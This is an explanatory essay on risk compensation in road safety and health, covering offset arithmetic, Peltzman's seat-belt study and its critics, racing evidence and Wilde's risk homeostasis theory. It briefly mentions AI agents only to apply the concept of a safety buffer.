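# Risk compensation: whether people and AI agents use up added safety margins

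## What risk compensation claims and how it is measured

Risk compensation means taking more risk in response to greater safety. The idea took shape in research on road traffic. In 1938, Gibson and Crooks argued that more efficient brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns the shorter stopping distance and leaves only the same relative margin as before (quoted in Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*). Researchers have since looked for the same pattern outside traffic. Underhill, in *Risk-Taking and Rulemaking*, cites studies suggesting that people vaccinated against Lyme disease became less careful about using tick repellent, and that smokers of low-tar cigarettes smoked more of them.

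A street experiment in Paris found a small risk compensation effect. In July and September 2021, an experimenter approached pedestrians waiting at a red light, stopped one metre away and asked for directions, sometimes wearing a surgical mask and sometimes not. A colleague noted how close the pedestrian then came. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across more than 4,500 encounters, pedestrians stood between 1 and 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. In a virtual-reality laboratory, 64 volunteers came 12 to 18% closer to a masked character than to an unmasked one. Volunteers whose estimate of the infection risk did not change with the mask did not come measurably closer, which suggests that the others came closer because they felt safer.

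So people do spend a little of the mask's protection. It would be a mistake to conclude that the mask is useless, and much of the quarrel over risk compensation comes from running together three claims of very different strength:

- Some behaviour changes.
- The change cancels part of the benefit.
- The change cancels all of it.

The distances measured in Paris show only that behaviour changed. To test whether closer contact could cancel the benefit of masks, Aranguren and colleagues put their results into a model of contagion and chose assumptions unfavourable to masks. They assumed that a mask only halved the chance of infection, that it drew people 15 centimetres closer, and that these people already stood unusually close to others. In the model, masks still gave some protection in every age and sex group. The model's curve relating distance to infection is a plausible guess, so the result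 does not estimate how much masks protected people in Paris.

Studies of risk compensation often measure only changes in behaviour. In *Give PrEP a chance*, Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) complain that most of the literature on HIV prevention measures condom use and numbers of partners, when the evidence that matters would be a drop in how well a method prevents infection. Riskier behaviour can also leave a person safer overall. As Vrolix points out, a driver who speeds up after buying a car with airbags may still be less likely to die than in the old car at the old speed.

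Risk compensation is easily confused with moral hazard and disinhibition. Moral hazard, a term from insurance, means taking fewer precautions because somebody else will bear the cost of a loss. Disinhibition means no longer caring about the risk, whereas a person who compensates still cares and has only revised their estimate of it.

### Protection, limits and buffers

A protection makes a given risky act less likely to cause harm, or makes the harm less severe. For example, a guard rail along a cliff path makes people who walk along the edge less likely to fall. But it doesn't stop them from walking closer to the drop, running, or bringing small children along, and each of these uses up some of the added safety.

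A rule to stay two metres from the edge works differently. It is a limit, which restricts the act itself. A cap on the total risk that someone may run is also a limit. The two metres are the buffer, the distance between the limit and the point where harm begins. Walkers who obey the rule may walk right along the line, perhaps more carelessly than they would without a rule, but they are still two metres from the edge. They lose the buffer if they break the rule or if someone in charge moves the line closer to the edge.

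Real safety measures are harder to sort. In his lecture *Risky Business* (2000), Hedlund discusses safety features that manufacturers design into products, such as airbags and childproof caps, alongside laws that require people to act safely, such as seat-belt laws. A seat-belt law is a rule about conduct, but it gives the driver protection, since a belted driver can go as fast as an unbelted one. A speed limit, by contrast, restricts the risky act. An AI agent, a program that takes actions on its own towards a goal, can have a buffer in the same sense as the walker if its developers forbid it some harmless actions that lie close to harmful ones.

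### The offset and the break-even rule

The offset is the share of a measure's expected benefit that people lose through changed behaviour, so an offset of 100% means no net benefit. Suppose a device halves the number of deaths per crash, but drivers who have it crash 20% more often. Deaths then fall to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 of their previous number. This is a 40% reduction instead of the expected 50%, so the offset is 10 of the 50 expected percentage points, or 20%.

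Let e be a device's effectiveness, the fraction of harm it removes from each exposure. Each exposure then carries 1 − e of its old harm, so people would cancel the device's whole benefit if their exposure rose by a factor of 1/(1 − e). For a device that halves deaths per crash, the factor is 2, meaning drivers would have to crash twice as often. If exposure rises by a fraction r, the offset is r(1 − e)/e.

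The same 20% rise in crashes therefore has very different consequences depending on how good the protection is.

| Cut in deaths per crash | Rise in crashes that cancels it | Deaths if crashes rise 20% | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | up 8% | 180% |
| 25% | 33% | down 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 100% | down 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 900% | down 88% | about 2% |

People can easily cancel out weak protection by increasing their exposure. Very strong protection is nearly impossible to cancel out this way, because they would have to increase their exposure tenfold or more, and most people don't have the time or desire.

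The rule assumes that harm rises in proportion to exposure, which is not always true. *Linearity and Nonlinearity in HIV/STI Transmission* (Pinkerton, Chesson and colleagues, 2011) uses a mathematical model to examine this assumption for sexually transmitted infections. If one unprotected contact carries a 50% chance of infection and protection cuts that to 25%, the rule puts break-even at two protected contacts. Their combined risk is about 44%, because someone infected by the first contact cannot be infected again by the second, so some of the benefit remains. For speed, the rule errs in the opposite direction. Faster drivers have more crashes and worse ones, so counting only crashes understates the loss.

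An older notation covers a wider range of outcomes. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from the book *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, multiplies the expected change in safety by (1 + f) to get the actual change. The feedback term f is the offset with its sign reversed. At f = 0 nobody reacts, and at f = −1 the benefit is gone. Below −1 the measure does harm, and above zero people become more careful than before and the benefit exceeds the forecast. The chapter objects to the name "risk compensation" because using it means assuming both the direction of the response and its cause before anyone has measured either. That objection is fair, because drivers may arrive at the same offset for different reasons.

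One experiment in the chapter comes close to measuring risk compensation directly. Evans and Herman (1976) had drivers sit in a stationary car on a closed road and decide the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could switch the stationary car between full and restricted acceleration. Full acceleration added 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and drivers who had it accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, so they used up about three quarters of the added margin. The result is in seconds, so it doesn't show what share of deaths the better acceleration would have prevented.

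Outside such experiments, the expected benefit is hard to determine because it is the benefit there would have been if people had not changed their behaviour. Engineers can estimate it, for instance by calculating that a redesigned guard rail makes death on impact 10% less likely, but any error in their estimate then looks like a change in behaviour. Medical researchers would normally run a randomised trial with a placebo, but Underhill explains that such a trial cannot measure the effect of feeling protected, because participants do not know which pill they have and both groups feel equally protected. Measuring that effect would require openly giving a proven drug to one group and nothing to the other, which would be unethical. Most of the evidence therefore comes from weaker designs.

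### Deaths per what, and whose deaths

Suppose a new motorway halves deaths per kilometre and people respond by driving twice as far. Deaths per person stay the same, so the safety gain looks completely offset. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the risk of driving a given distance and the second measures each person's total risk. The extra driving counts as risk compensation only if people drive further because the road feels safe, rather than because it is quick or they have grown richer.

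Whether injuries are counted per crash or per registered car has reversed the conclusion in practice. Science Serving Society reports that a driver in a crash between two small cars was 2.35 times as likely to be killed or seriously injured as a driver in a crash between two large ones. Per registered car, however, the small-car crashes produced 30% fewer deaths and injuries because they happened much less often. This may be partly because people who know their car is flimsy drive more cautiously. It may also be partly because people who like speed buy bigger cars, which would lower the small-car crash rate without any driver changing their behavior.

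Raw accident counts can exaggerate a difference in risk even when they get its direction right. Herms (1972) recorded 177 pedestrians hit on 400 marked crossings over five years, nearly six times the 31 hit on 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but these were still about twice as dangerous per pedestrian. That comparison leaves open whether slower or less attentive walkers favoured the marked crossings.

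American traffic deaths per kilometre travelled fell by 94% between 1921 and 2002, according to Evans (2004), in *Measures to improve traffic safety*, so the risk of driving a kilometre is not fixed. The figure does not by itself show how deaths per person changed, because Americans came to drive much further. A rate for driving alone would also miss some responses to a change in risk. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, list three ways people might cancel such a change: behaving differently within the activity, switching to another mode of travel, or avoiding the danger altogether. Deaths per kilometre driven would not show, for example, that someone had switched from the train to a car because cars had become safer.

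Risk compensation can also harm people the safety device doesn't protect. Clemson University's *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* observes that a belted driver who speeds up keeps the belt's protection, while pedestrians and cyclists are exposed to the higher speed without a belt. Suppose that 100 drivers and 20 pedestrians died each year before the introduction of the device that halves drivers' deaths per crash. If crashes of every kind then rise by 20%, driver deaths fall to 60 and pedestrian deaths rise to 24. Total deaths fall from 120 to 84, but they would have fallen to 70 if driving had not changed. The offset is 20% for drivers alone and 28% for everyone. More importantly, four more pedestrians die each year despite the lower total.

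Male circumcision lowers men's risk of acquiring HIV. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* discusses models showing that if condom use collapsed, women who wrongly believed their circumcised partners were free of HIV could face more risk, even as infections in the whole population fell. Studies of risk compensation therefore need to measure harm to third parties separately from the total effect.

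### Three positions

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers trade added safety for speed and other things they want. The resulting loss of benefit is now called the Peltzman effect. His theory does not specify the size of the offset, as Vrolix notes, but his own data led him to think it was roughly complete for American car-safety rules. Gerald Wilde went further with risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches the level they accept, their "target risk", so that accident losses eventually return to their old level. A third view, opposed to both, is that compensation is usually partial and depends on the measure. Smeed made the main point in 1949, in a passage that Science Serving Society quotes. He expected motorists to have some tendency to use up improvements, but saw no reason why this should always restore exactly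 the old number of accidents.

The positions differ partly on what motivates drivers. If drivers want to arrive sooner, they will give up safety only where doing so saves time, so a protection that doesn't help them save time should keep its full benefit. If they are aiming for a certain level of risk, they should offset even that protection in some other way. The positions also differ on whether people notice a protection they can't feel while driving, how long any gain lasts once they are used to it, and whether it is risk per kilometre, per hour or per person that stays constant, if anything does.

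## Peltzman's case: drivers trade safety for speed

In the mid to late 1960s, the American government required carmakers to fit new cars with safety devices. According to Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), these included seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, windshields that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. These devices protect people without restricting how they drive. Engineering studies implied that annual American road deaths would be 20% higher without them.

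Peltzman, of the University of Chicago, concluded in 1975 that the devices had not reduced road deaths. The abstract of his paper, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, reprinted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, describes the offset as "virtually complete". In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) credit Lave and Weber with suggesting in 1970 that drivers trade away added safety, and Peltzman with the first rigorous application of the idea.

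### Driving intensity as something drivers buy

Peltzman compared driving to the choice between leisure and income. People who want more free time have to give up some income, and drivers who want more of what he called "driving intensity" have to accept a higher chance of injury. Driving intensity includes speed, following the car in front closely, taking chances at junctions and talking on the phone. Drivers value it because it saves time or because they enjoy it.

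A seat belt reduces the injuries a driver can expect from going a little faster, so drivers will tend to speed up, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. As Oi explained in *Safety at Any Price?* in 1977, people generally take on more risk until the benefit of a little more equals the expected losses from the extra accidents. Drivers only have to notice that a crash would now hurt them less and care about getting somewhere sooner. They don't have to be reckless or misjudge the danger.

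The same reasoning implies that people drive more carefully when they have less protection. LibreTexts repeats the economist Armen Alchian's suggestion to mount a spear on every steering wheel, pointing at the driver's heart, which he expected would greatly reduce tailgating. The economist David Henderson gives a milder example on Econlib. His young daughter once asked to undo her seat belt on the motorway to fetch a book, and he let her, but slowed from between 65 and 70 miles per hour to 55 while she was unbelted. Henderson knew exactly when and for how long she was unprotected. A driver who has worn a belt for years gets no such reminder, so the story is better evidence that people can respond this way than that they usually do.

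In Peltzman's theory, income affects road safety in two opposite ways. Richer people's time is worth more, which gives them a reason to hurry, but they can also afford safer cars. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, notes that Peltzman therefore left open whether rising incomes would make roads safer or more dangerous. This matters for Peltzman's estimate because American incomes were changing at the same time as American cars.

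Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, objected that driving more intensely is itself a benefit. A driver who gets home ten minutes earlier at the old level of risk is better off. Peltzman was asking only whether the law had achieved its stated goal of reducing deaths and serious injuries. Even a complete offset would therefore not prove that the devices were worthless to drivers, though pedestrians get none of the time savings.

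### How Peltzman estimated the offset

To measure what the devices had achieved, Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without regulation. He based this prediction on equations relating published figures on road deaths to economic and other factors. The difference between the predicted and actual death rates was his estimate of the benefit. In a 2016 interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled giving this calculation to his research assistant, who could not find any benefit.

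Peltzman's figures over time also suggested that the devices had saved some car occupants, but that more pedestrians had died and more nonfatal crashes had occurred. The Fraser Institute's account adds that motorcyclists' deaths rose too. Cafe Hayek's *What Peltzman Found* (2006) sums up the result as more crashes, each less harmful to the people in the car. This is what we would expect if drivers responded to the added protection by increasing their driving intensity. If the devices had failed to work, there would be no reason for occupants' deaths to fall and pedestrians' deaths to rise.

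The evidence for this shift was weaker than the summaries suggest. Peltzman's own abstract says that it appeared in the time series (figures for successive years) but not in the cross-section (a comparison of different places at one time). The abstract of his other 1975 publication on the subject, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, is also more guarded, describing the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". In the 2016 interview he said that driver deaths had not changed, whereas the 1975 abstract reports some saving of occupants' lives.

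Attributing the whole "virtually complete" offset to risk compensation overstates what Peltzman claimed about drivers. He gave two reasons why the engineering forecast was too high. One was the response of drivers. The other was that some buyers would have wanted safer cars anyway, so the law was not responsible for all the seat belts on the road. If half of all buyers would have chosen a belt without the law, for example, the law would have achieved much less than the engineers forecast, even if no driver had changed speed.

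### When the offset is complete

A small model can calculate how much of a protection drivers would use up. Let s be speed, which stands for driving intensity. The driver's expected harm on a trip is k·a·s^n, where a is a constant, n describes how steeply harm rises with speed, and k is the share of harm left after protection. Without protection k is 1, and with a device that halves the harm at any given speed k is 0.5. The marginal benefit of speed (the benefit of going slightly faster) is b·s^(−m), where the constant b sets how much the driver values speed and m describes how quickly the value of extra speed falls as speed rises.

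The driver speeds up until the marginal benefit equals the marginal harm:

b·s^(−m) = k·a·n·s^(n−1)

Solving for s gives

s = (b / (k·a·n))^(1/(n+m−1))

so the chosen speed varies as k^(−1/(n+m−1)). Harm depends on k directly and also through the speed that the driver chooses. Putting the chosen speed back into k·a·s^n shows that harm varies as

k^((m−1)/(n+m−1))

The offset is complete when this exponent is zero, which happens when m = 1. Protection still reduces harm if m is above 1 and increases it if m is below 1. The table shows the results for a device that halves the harm at any given speed, when harm rises with the fourth power of speed (n = 4).

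| How fast the value of speed falls | Chosen speed | Harm to the driver | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3 | up 12% | down 21% | 59% |
| m = 2 | up 15% | down 13% | 74% |
| m = 1 | up 19% | unchanged | 100% |
| m = 0.5 | up 22% | up 10% | 121% |
| Speed held fixed | unchanged | down 50% | 0% |

If drivers speed up enough to lose three quarters of a protection's benefit, a small further increase in speed, about 7 percentage points, would make the protection harmful.

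A driver who values speed only for shortening the trip has m = 2, because the time saved by each extra mile per hour falls with the square of speed. On a 60-mile trip, going from 30 to 60 miles per hour saves an hour, but going from 60 to 90 saves only 20 minutes. This driver keeps some of the protection. The offset is complete only if the value of extra speed falls more slowly, so that each further 10% of speed is worth as much as the last. That might be true of a driver who enjoys going fast, but it probably isn't true of someone who just wants to get to work.

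Speed stays fixed if traffic is too heavy to go faster, if the police enforce a speed limit, or if the driver has not noticed the safety device. The device then keeps its full benefit, at least as far as speed is concerned. Keeler points out that a speed limit restricts only one part of driving intensity, and drivers may still accelerate, brake and take corners faster.

Other economic models give different results. In a LibreTexts teaching model, the driver always ends up with the same accident risk (50% in the worked example), however safe the car is. If the car becomes twice as safe, the driver doubles the driving intensity and the risk stays at 50%, whereas it would fall to 25% if driving did not change. LibreTexts acknowledges that this complete offset results from the formula it chose for the driver's preferences. Winston and colleagues use a more general model, in which the driver may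 take all the benefit of an airbag as safety, take all of it as driving intensity, divide it between the two, or end up less safe than before. Economic theory gives a reason to expect some offset, but its size depends on how much drivers value speed and has to be measured.

Pedestrian deaths can bring the total offset close to 100% even when drivers keep part of the benefit. If deaths would be 20% higher without a set of devices, the devices should cut deaths by a sixth. Suppose 100 drivers and 20 pedestrians are killed each year, and the devices remove a sixth of the drivers' risk at any given speed, with m = 2 and n = 4. Drivers then go about 4% faster, and their deaths fall to 96 instead of the 83 expected at the old speed. The devices don't protect pedestrians, so pedestrian deaths rise with the fourth power of speed, from 20 to 23. The total is still almost 120. The offset is 79% for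 drivers alone and 97% for drivers and pedestrians together.

With these invented figures, fewer drivers die, more pedestrians die and the total barely changes, which closely matches Peltzman's result. The drivers only have to speed up slightly, from 60 miles per hour to about 62. This makes Peltzman's finding less surprising, but whether it is true depends on his statistics.

### The reanalyses

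Economists and lawyers at first received the study well. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile of Peltzman, describes a 1975 conference where forty professors of law and economics discussed the study. According to the profile, they criticized only the general limits of this kind of statistics. More specific criticism soon followed.

H. C. Joksch reconstructed Peltzman's time-series equations and found them unstable. His critique appeared with Peltzman's reply as Joksch and Peltzman (1976), *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*. Joksch argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and omitted important ones. Several variables also moved together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The results over time disagreed with the results across places, and Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual accidents.

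The instability is the most damaging of these points, because Peltzman measures the benefit as the difference between the deaths forecast without the devices and the deaths counted. If the devices cut deaths by a sixth, a forecast that was a sixth too low would hide the whole benefit.

Leon Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed the finding about people outside the car. He objected that Peltzman had combined death rates that should have been kept separate and had used poor proxies for some variables. For example, motorcyclist deaths can rise because more people ride, or fall because a state requires helmets, without any change in how people drive cars. When Robertson accounted for the different involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed the distorting proxies, the results indicated that regulation had reduced deaths.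 He found that pedestrian deaths had not changed with regulation, and he saw no evidence of riskier driving in the regulated cars.

Later researchers reached similar conclusions about the total. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that the result of the main study claiming no benefit was sensitive to reasonable changes in the model. Their own analysis of death rates suggested that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no evidence of an offset.

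Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour over time, but the engineering benefits of the devices appeared to "swamp" it. This is the most useful of the early replies because it separates two claims that were combined in Peltzman's result. Drivers may well respond to protection as his theory predicts, and the devices may still save most of the lives that engineers expected.

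| Study | Did the devices reduce deaths? | Did drivers offset the benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Peltzman, 1975 | No | Yes, almost completely when combined with buyers' own demand for safety |
| Robertson, 1977 | Yes | No evidence of it |
| Graham and Garber, 1984 | Yes, by tens of thousands in the 1970s | Not enough to cancel the benefit |
| Crandall and Graham, 1984 | Yes | Some, much smaller than the benefit |
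| Garbacz, 1985 | Yes | Little or none |

Robertson also studied individual vehicles rather than national totals. His *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981) compared regulated with unregulated vehicles, allowing for type and age, using data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. He estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists for the distance they travelled, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts that they would have more.

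Such comparisons can also mislead, because people choose their cars. Winston and colleagues found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely than others to acquire airbags and antilock brakes. If careful people also bought the newer, regulated cars of the 1970s, those cars would have had fewer collisions even if the devices had made each driver slightly bolder. Robertson's figures are therefore evidence against a large rise in dangerous driving, but they can't rule out a small one.

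Some later studies supported Peltzman's view. Keeler compared 2,627 American counties in 1970 and 1980, controlling for factors such as income, education, alcohol consumption, fuel sales and distance from a hospital. None of his estimates showed a statistically significant effect of device regulation on deaths, which he read as some support for the offset. That support is fairly weak, because a real benefit can go undetected if it is measured poorly, and Keeler had to infer how regulated each county's cars were from registration records.

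Winston and colleagues' study of airbags has a similar problem. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag. Government engineers had estimated that early airbags would reduce the chance of an injury by 20%, but in the sample airbags had no statistically significant effect on either collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips. However, the original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. A 20% reduction would have meant only three or four fewer, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An airbag also does nothing to prevent a collision, so drivers who took more risks because they had one should have had more collisions than before, but the study found no significant rise.

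Two members of that team, Maheshri and Winston (2026), have since argued in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that most road-safety research cannot measure an offset. Police reports cover only trips that ended in a crash, so they leave out trips on which a device or a cautious driver prevented one. Nobody can be hurt in a driving simulator, so the driver has no reason to trade speed against safety in the usual way. National or state totals avoid these problems, but they give a credible answer only where something like a natural experiment has occurred, for instance when a rule changes in some states but not others. The federal standards of the 1960s applied to the whole country, so Peltzman and his critics had no unaffected states for comparison.

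In the 2016 interview, Peltzman called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it today to do it again. He also complained that people had wrongly taken him to be against wearing seat belts. But he stood by the theory, and said his critics disputed only the size of the response in particular cases. That is a fair description of Crandall and Graham, but less fair to Robertson, who concluded in 1977 that the evidence did not support Peltzman's theory of driver behaviour.

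The reanalyses make it unlikely that drivers completely offset the benefit of the American standards. Several researchers found that the devices saved lives, and Peltzman's contrary result depended on details of his equations. A partial offset is more plausible, because even a driver in the model who wants only to save time would use up part of the added protection. The studies disagree about whether real drivers did so to any noticeable extent.

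### Racing drivers

Motor racing seems a good place to look for a large offset. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that drivers in Formula One, the international racing championship, became more reckless as their cars became safer. Between 1963 and 1973, safety changes on average left the number of driver casualties unchanged. The response was larger when the analysis considered only changes in a driver's chance of dying once an accident had happened. Most of the American standards were meant to provide this kind of protection, which k represents in the model.

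Several features of racing make a complete offset more likely. Driving slightly faster can win a race, whereas it saves a commuter only a minute. Extra speed therefore keeps its value in a race, which in the model means a low m. Racetracks also have no ordinary speed limits or traffic lights. Professional drivers know their cars well and are likely to notice what a safety change allows them to do. They have also chosen a job that would put off most people who dislike danger.

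Racing drivers also face pressure from rivals. If one driver uses a safer car to brake later into a corner, the others lose places unless they do the same. They may all take the added risk even if they would all prefer to keep the added safety. On an ordinary road, a driver who lets others pass loses very little. A 100% offset in Formula One therefore doesn't imply that the offset is nearly as large among people driving to work.

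Even in racing, drivers do not always use up the whole benefit of a safety device. The Fraser Institute quotes a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison of a rule in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, that made drivers wear a head and neck restraint. Accidents per race increased, as Peltzman's theory predicts, but serious injuries to drivers almost completely disappeared. To cancel out the protection, drivers would have had to crash many times as often, and few races could be completed with that many crashes.

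## Wilde's case: people keep risk at a chosen level

The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that drivers eventually offset all of a safety device's protection, rather than trading only part of it for speed. Under his theory of risk homeostasis, a safety measure can't reduce accidents for long unless it changes drivers' target risk, the level of risk they accept.

*Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, illustrates the theory with an imaginary cigarette that is half as deadly as an ordinary one and otherwise identical. If smokers limited their smoking only out of concern for their health, they would smoke twice as much. Fewer would quit and more people would start, so deaths from smoking would rise. But people would accept only so much danger in total, so they would cut down on other unhealthy habits, and deaths from all unhealthy habits, including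 smoking, would stay about the same.

### The feedback loop

Four expected costs and benefits determine a driver's target risk:

- the benefits of risky behaviour, such as arriving early
- the costs of risky behaviour, such as a repair bill
- the benefits of safe behaviour, such as a cheaper insurance policy
- the costs of safe behaviour, such as a longer journey

Target risk rises when risky behaviour has more benefits or safe behaviour has more drawbacks, and falls when risky behaviour has more drawbacks or safe behaviour has more benefits. A driver will therefore accept more risk when late for a job interview than on a Sunday outing, even if they don't enjoy danger.

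The rest of the process is a loop:

1. The driver estimates how risky the current situation is.
2. The driver compares this perceived risk with the target.
3. If the perceived risk is too low, the driver does something riskier, such as speeding up. If it is too high, the driver takes more care.
4. Every action carries some chance of an accident, and the actions of all road users over a year produce that year's accident toll.
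5. The toll affects how dangerous the survivors think the roads are, which changes their next estimate.

The last step can be slow, because people may take a long time to notice that accidents have become rarer. Until then they guess how much a new measure protects them. Accidents fall for a while if they underestimate the protection and compensate too little, and rise if they overestimate it. In either case, people eventually correct their estimate as they see how many accidents happen.

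Wilde compares the process to a thermostat. Opening a window cools a room only until the heating catches up, so a lasting change requires turning the dial. A slow thermometer makes the temperature swing more widely around the setting without changing the average. But a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high leaves the room two degrees too cold. Likewise, actual risk can stay above or below the target only if people consistently misjudge the risk.

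### What the theory predicts

Jackson (1991), in *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory*, gives Wilde's formula for the total accident loss:

A = R × H × N

Here A is the loss from all accidents, including injuries and economic costs, R is the average target risk, H is the average hours each person spends on the road, and N is the number of people. Suppose a million people each spend 300 hours a year on the road and accept one injury per 100,000 hours. They will have 3,000 injuries a year. If engineers make the roads safer, people will drive less cautiously until there are 3,000 injuries a year again.

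In Peltzman's model, drivers can keep some of a measure's benefit as safety, because safety is one of several things they want. Jackson points out that drivers who try to match perceived risk to a target have no reason to keep any of it.

In the formula, R fixes the loss per hour on the road. The loss per head stays the same only if people don't change their hours. If safer roads led the million people to drive 400 hours a year instead of 300, their yearly injuries would rise from 3,000 to 4,000, even though each hour was as risky as before. Wilde applies the theory to yearly accident rates per head as well as to rates per hour, so he also needs to assume that hours are steady or that people take them into account.

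The loss per mile can fall far without contradicting the theory. One injury per 100,000 hours is one per 3 million miles at 30 miles per hour, and one per 6 million miles at 60. If drivers accept the same risk per hour on two roads, and one road has half as many accidents per mile, its traffic should move twice as fast.

This prediction is unusually precise, and Jackson applies it to the marked pedestrian crossings that Herms found to be twice as dangerous per pedestrian as unmarked ones. If the same kinds of people use both, they should walk across the marked crossings at half the speed. Jackson had no measurements of walking speed, only his impression that people run across unmarked crossings more often, but someone could test the prediction with a stopwatch.

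Wilde's theory predicts that limits on particular acts will work no better than protections. Drivers held to a speed limit will take other risks until their total risk is back at the target. A penalty for having an accident is more promising, because drivers can't escape it by switching to another kind of risky behaviour.

### Changing the target

Wilde therefore wanted governments and employers to change the four costs and benefits, by making risky behaviour less rewarding or more costly, or safe behaviour more rewarding or less costly. For example, a delivery company that pays its drivers by the hour instead of by the parcel gives them less reason to rush.

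Wilde preferred rewards to punishments. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, punishment causes resentment, and treating people as irresponsible may encourage them to behave irresponsibly. Rules about particular acts, such as wearing safety equipment, also cannot cover every dangerous thing people do, whereas a reward for going a year without an accident does.

Some evidence supports the remedy. In a Californian experiment, drivers could extend their licence by a year free of charge for each year without an accident. The accident rate fell by 22% in the first year, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia. A 1989 review by McAfee and Winn found that incentives or feedback improved safety or reduced accidents in every workplace study they examined, at least in the short term.

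Schemes that reward people for avoiding accidents also give them a reason not to report accidents. Wilde accepts that this happens but says it affects only minor accidents, since a broken finger is easier to hide than a death. That is a fair reply for deaths, but most accidents are minor, so under-reporting could still account for part of a fall in the total. He also acknowledges that no well-controlled experiment had varied one feature of an incentive scheme while keeping the others constant.

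Even a large, real effect would not show that people have a fixed target level of risk, because Peltzman would also expect drivers to take more care when they have more to lose from an accident. To support Wilde's theory, the evidence would also have to show that safety measures that don't change these incentives have no lasting effect.

### Sweden changes sides

In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right. Serious accidents at first fell considerably, then returned to their previous trend. The same happened in Iceland when it switched. Wilde argues that people expected the roads to be more dangerous and drove very cautiously, then relaxed when they found they had overestimated the danger. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a published debate by Wilde, Robertson and Pless, includes these switches among the arguments for homeostasis.

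The Swedish switch is good evidence that people drive more carefully when they feel less safe. It fits the feedback loop well, because accidents fell while drivers overestimated the danger and rose when they corrected their mistake. Drivers may also have had fewer accidents simply because an unfamiliar task held their attention.

But the switch doesn't test Wilde's main claim. As Hoyes and colleagues point out, neither side of the road is inherently more dangerous. Once Swedes were used to driving on the right, their roads were about as safe as before, so almost any theory would predict a return to the old accident trend. A real test would be whether accident losses return to their old level after a change that makes the roads permanently safer.

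Kallberg's 1992 Finnish study of reflector posts comes closer. The posts make the edge of the road easier to see at night. Researchers compared 548 kilometres of randomly selected road with posts to 586 kilometres without them, all with a speed limit of 80 kilometres per hour. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and there was no sign of fewer accidents per kilometre and, if anything, there were more.

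This suggests that drivers used up the whole benefit of seeing the road better, if the posts had any benefit. The result is worse for safety than Wilde's formula predicts, because people who drive faster while keeping their risk per hour constant should have fewer accidents per kilometre. Drivers who overestimated the posts' benefit could have more accidents per kilometre, but under the theory only until they learned of their mistake.

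In 1964 Taylor measured drivers' galvanic skin response, an electrical sign of tension, on suburban roads with different accident rates, amounts of traffic and numbers of side roads. Jackson reports that the rate of these responses per minute stayed the same across these roads, because drivers slowed down where there were more hazards. They may have been keeping their perceived risk steady, but they may also have been keeping the difficulty of the task steady, since drivers need more time to watch more junctions.

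### Tests in games and simulators

Psychologists have also looked for homeostasis in the laboratory, where they can control what people gain or lose by taking risks. In a 1970 experiment by Cownie, seven people played a game in which they could win more money on each turn by risking an "accident". A letter from A to J marked how hazardous each turn was, but players had to learn from experience what the letters meant. They adjusted their stakes so that they took about the same risk whatever the hazard.

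Jackson thought such games incomplete as tests of Wilde's theory. They could show that people compensate for a change in hazard, but a full test also has to compare a change in people's motives with a restriction on what they may do. He therefore varied both in a driving simulator. Thirteen men and eleven women each drove four ten-minute sessions, covering every combination of two speed limits and two accident penalties:

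| | Accident costs 50 cents | Accident costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| High speed limit | Session type 1 | Session type 2 |
| Low speed limit | Session type 3 | Session type 4 |

Drivers also paid a fine for exceeding the speed limit. If Wilde was right, they would have more accidents when accidents cost them less, and the speed limit would have little effect on how many they had. Jackson's results were consistent with both predictions.

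The result for accident penalties is plausible, but Peltzman would expect it too, so it doesn't favour Wilde's theory over his. The result for speed limits is the one that matters, but with 24 people driving for 20 minutes under each limit, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the lower limit.

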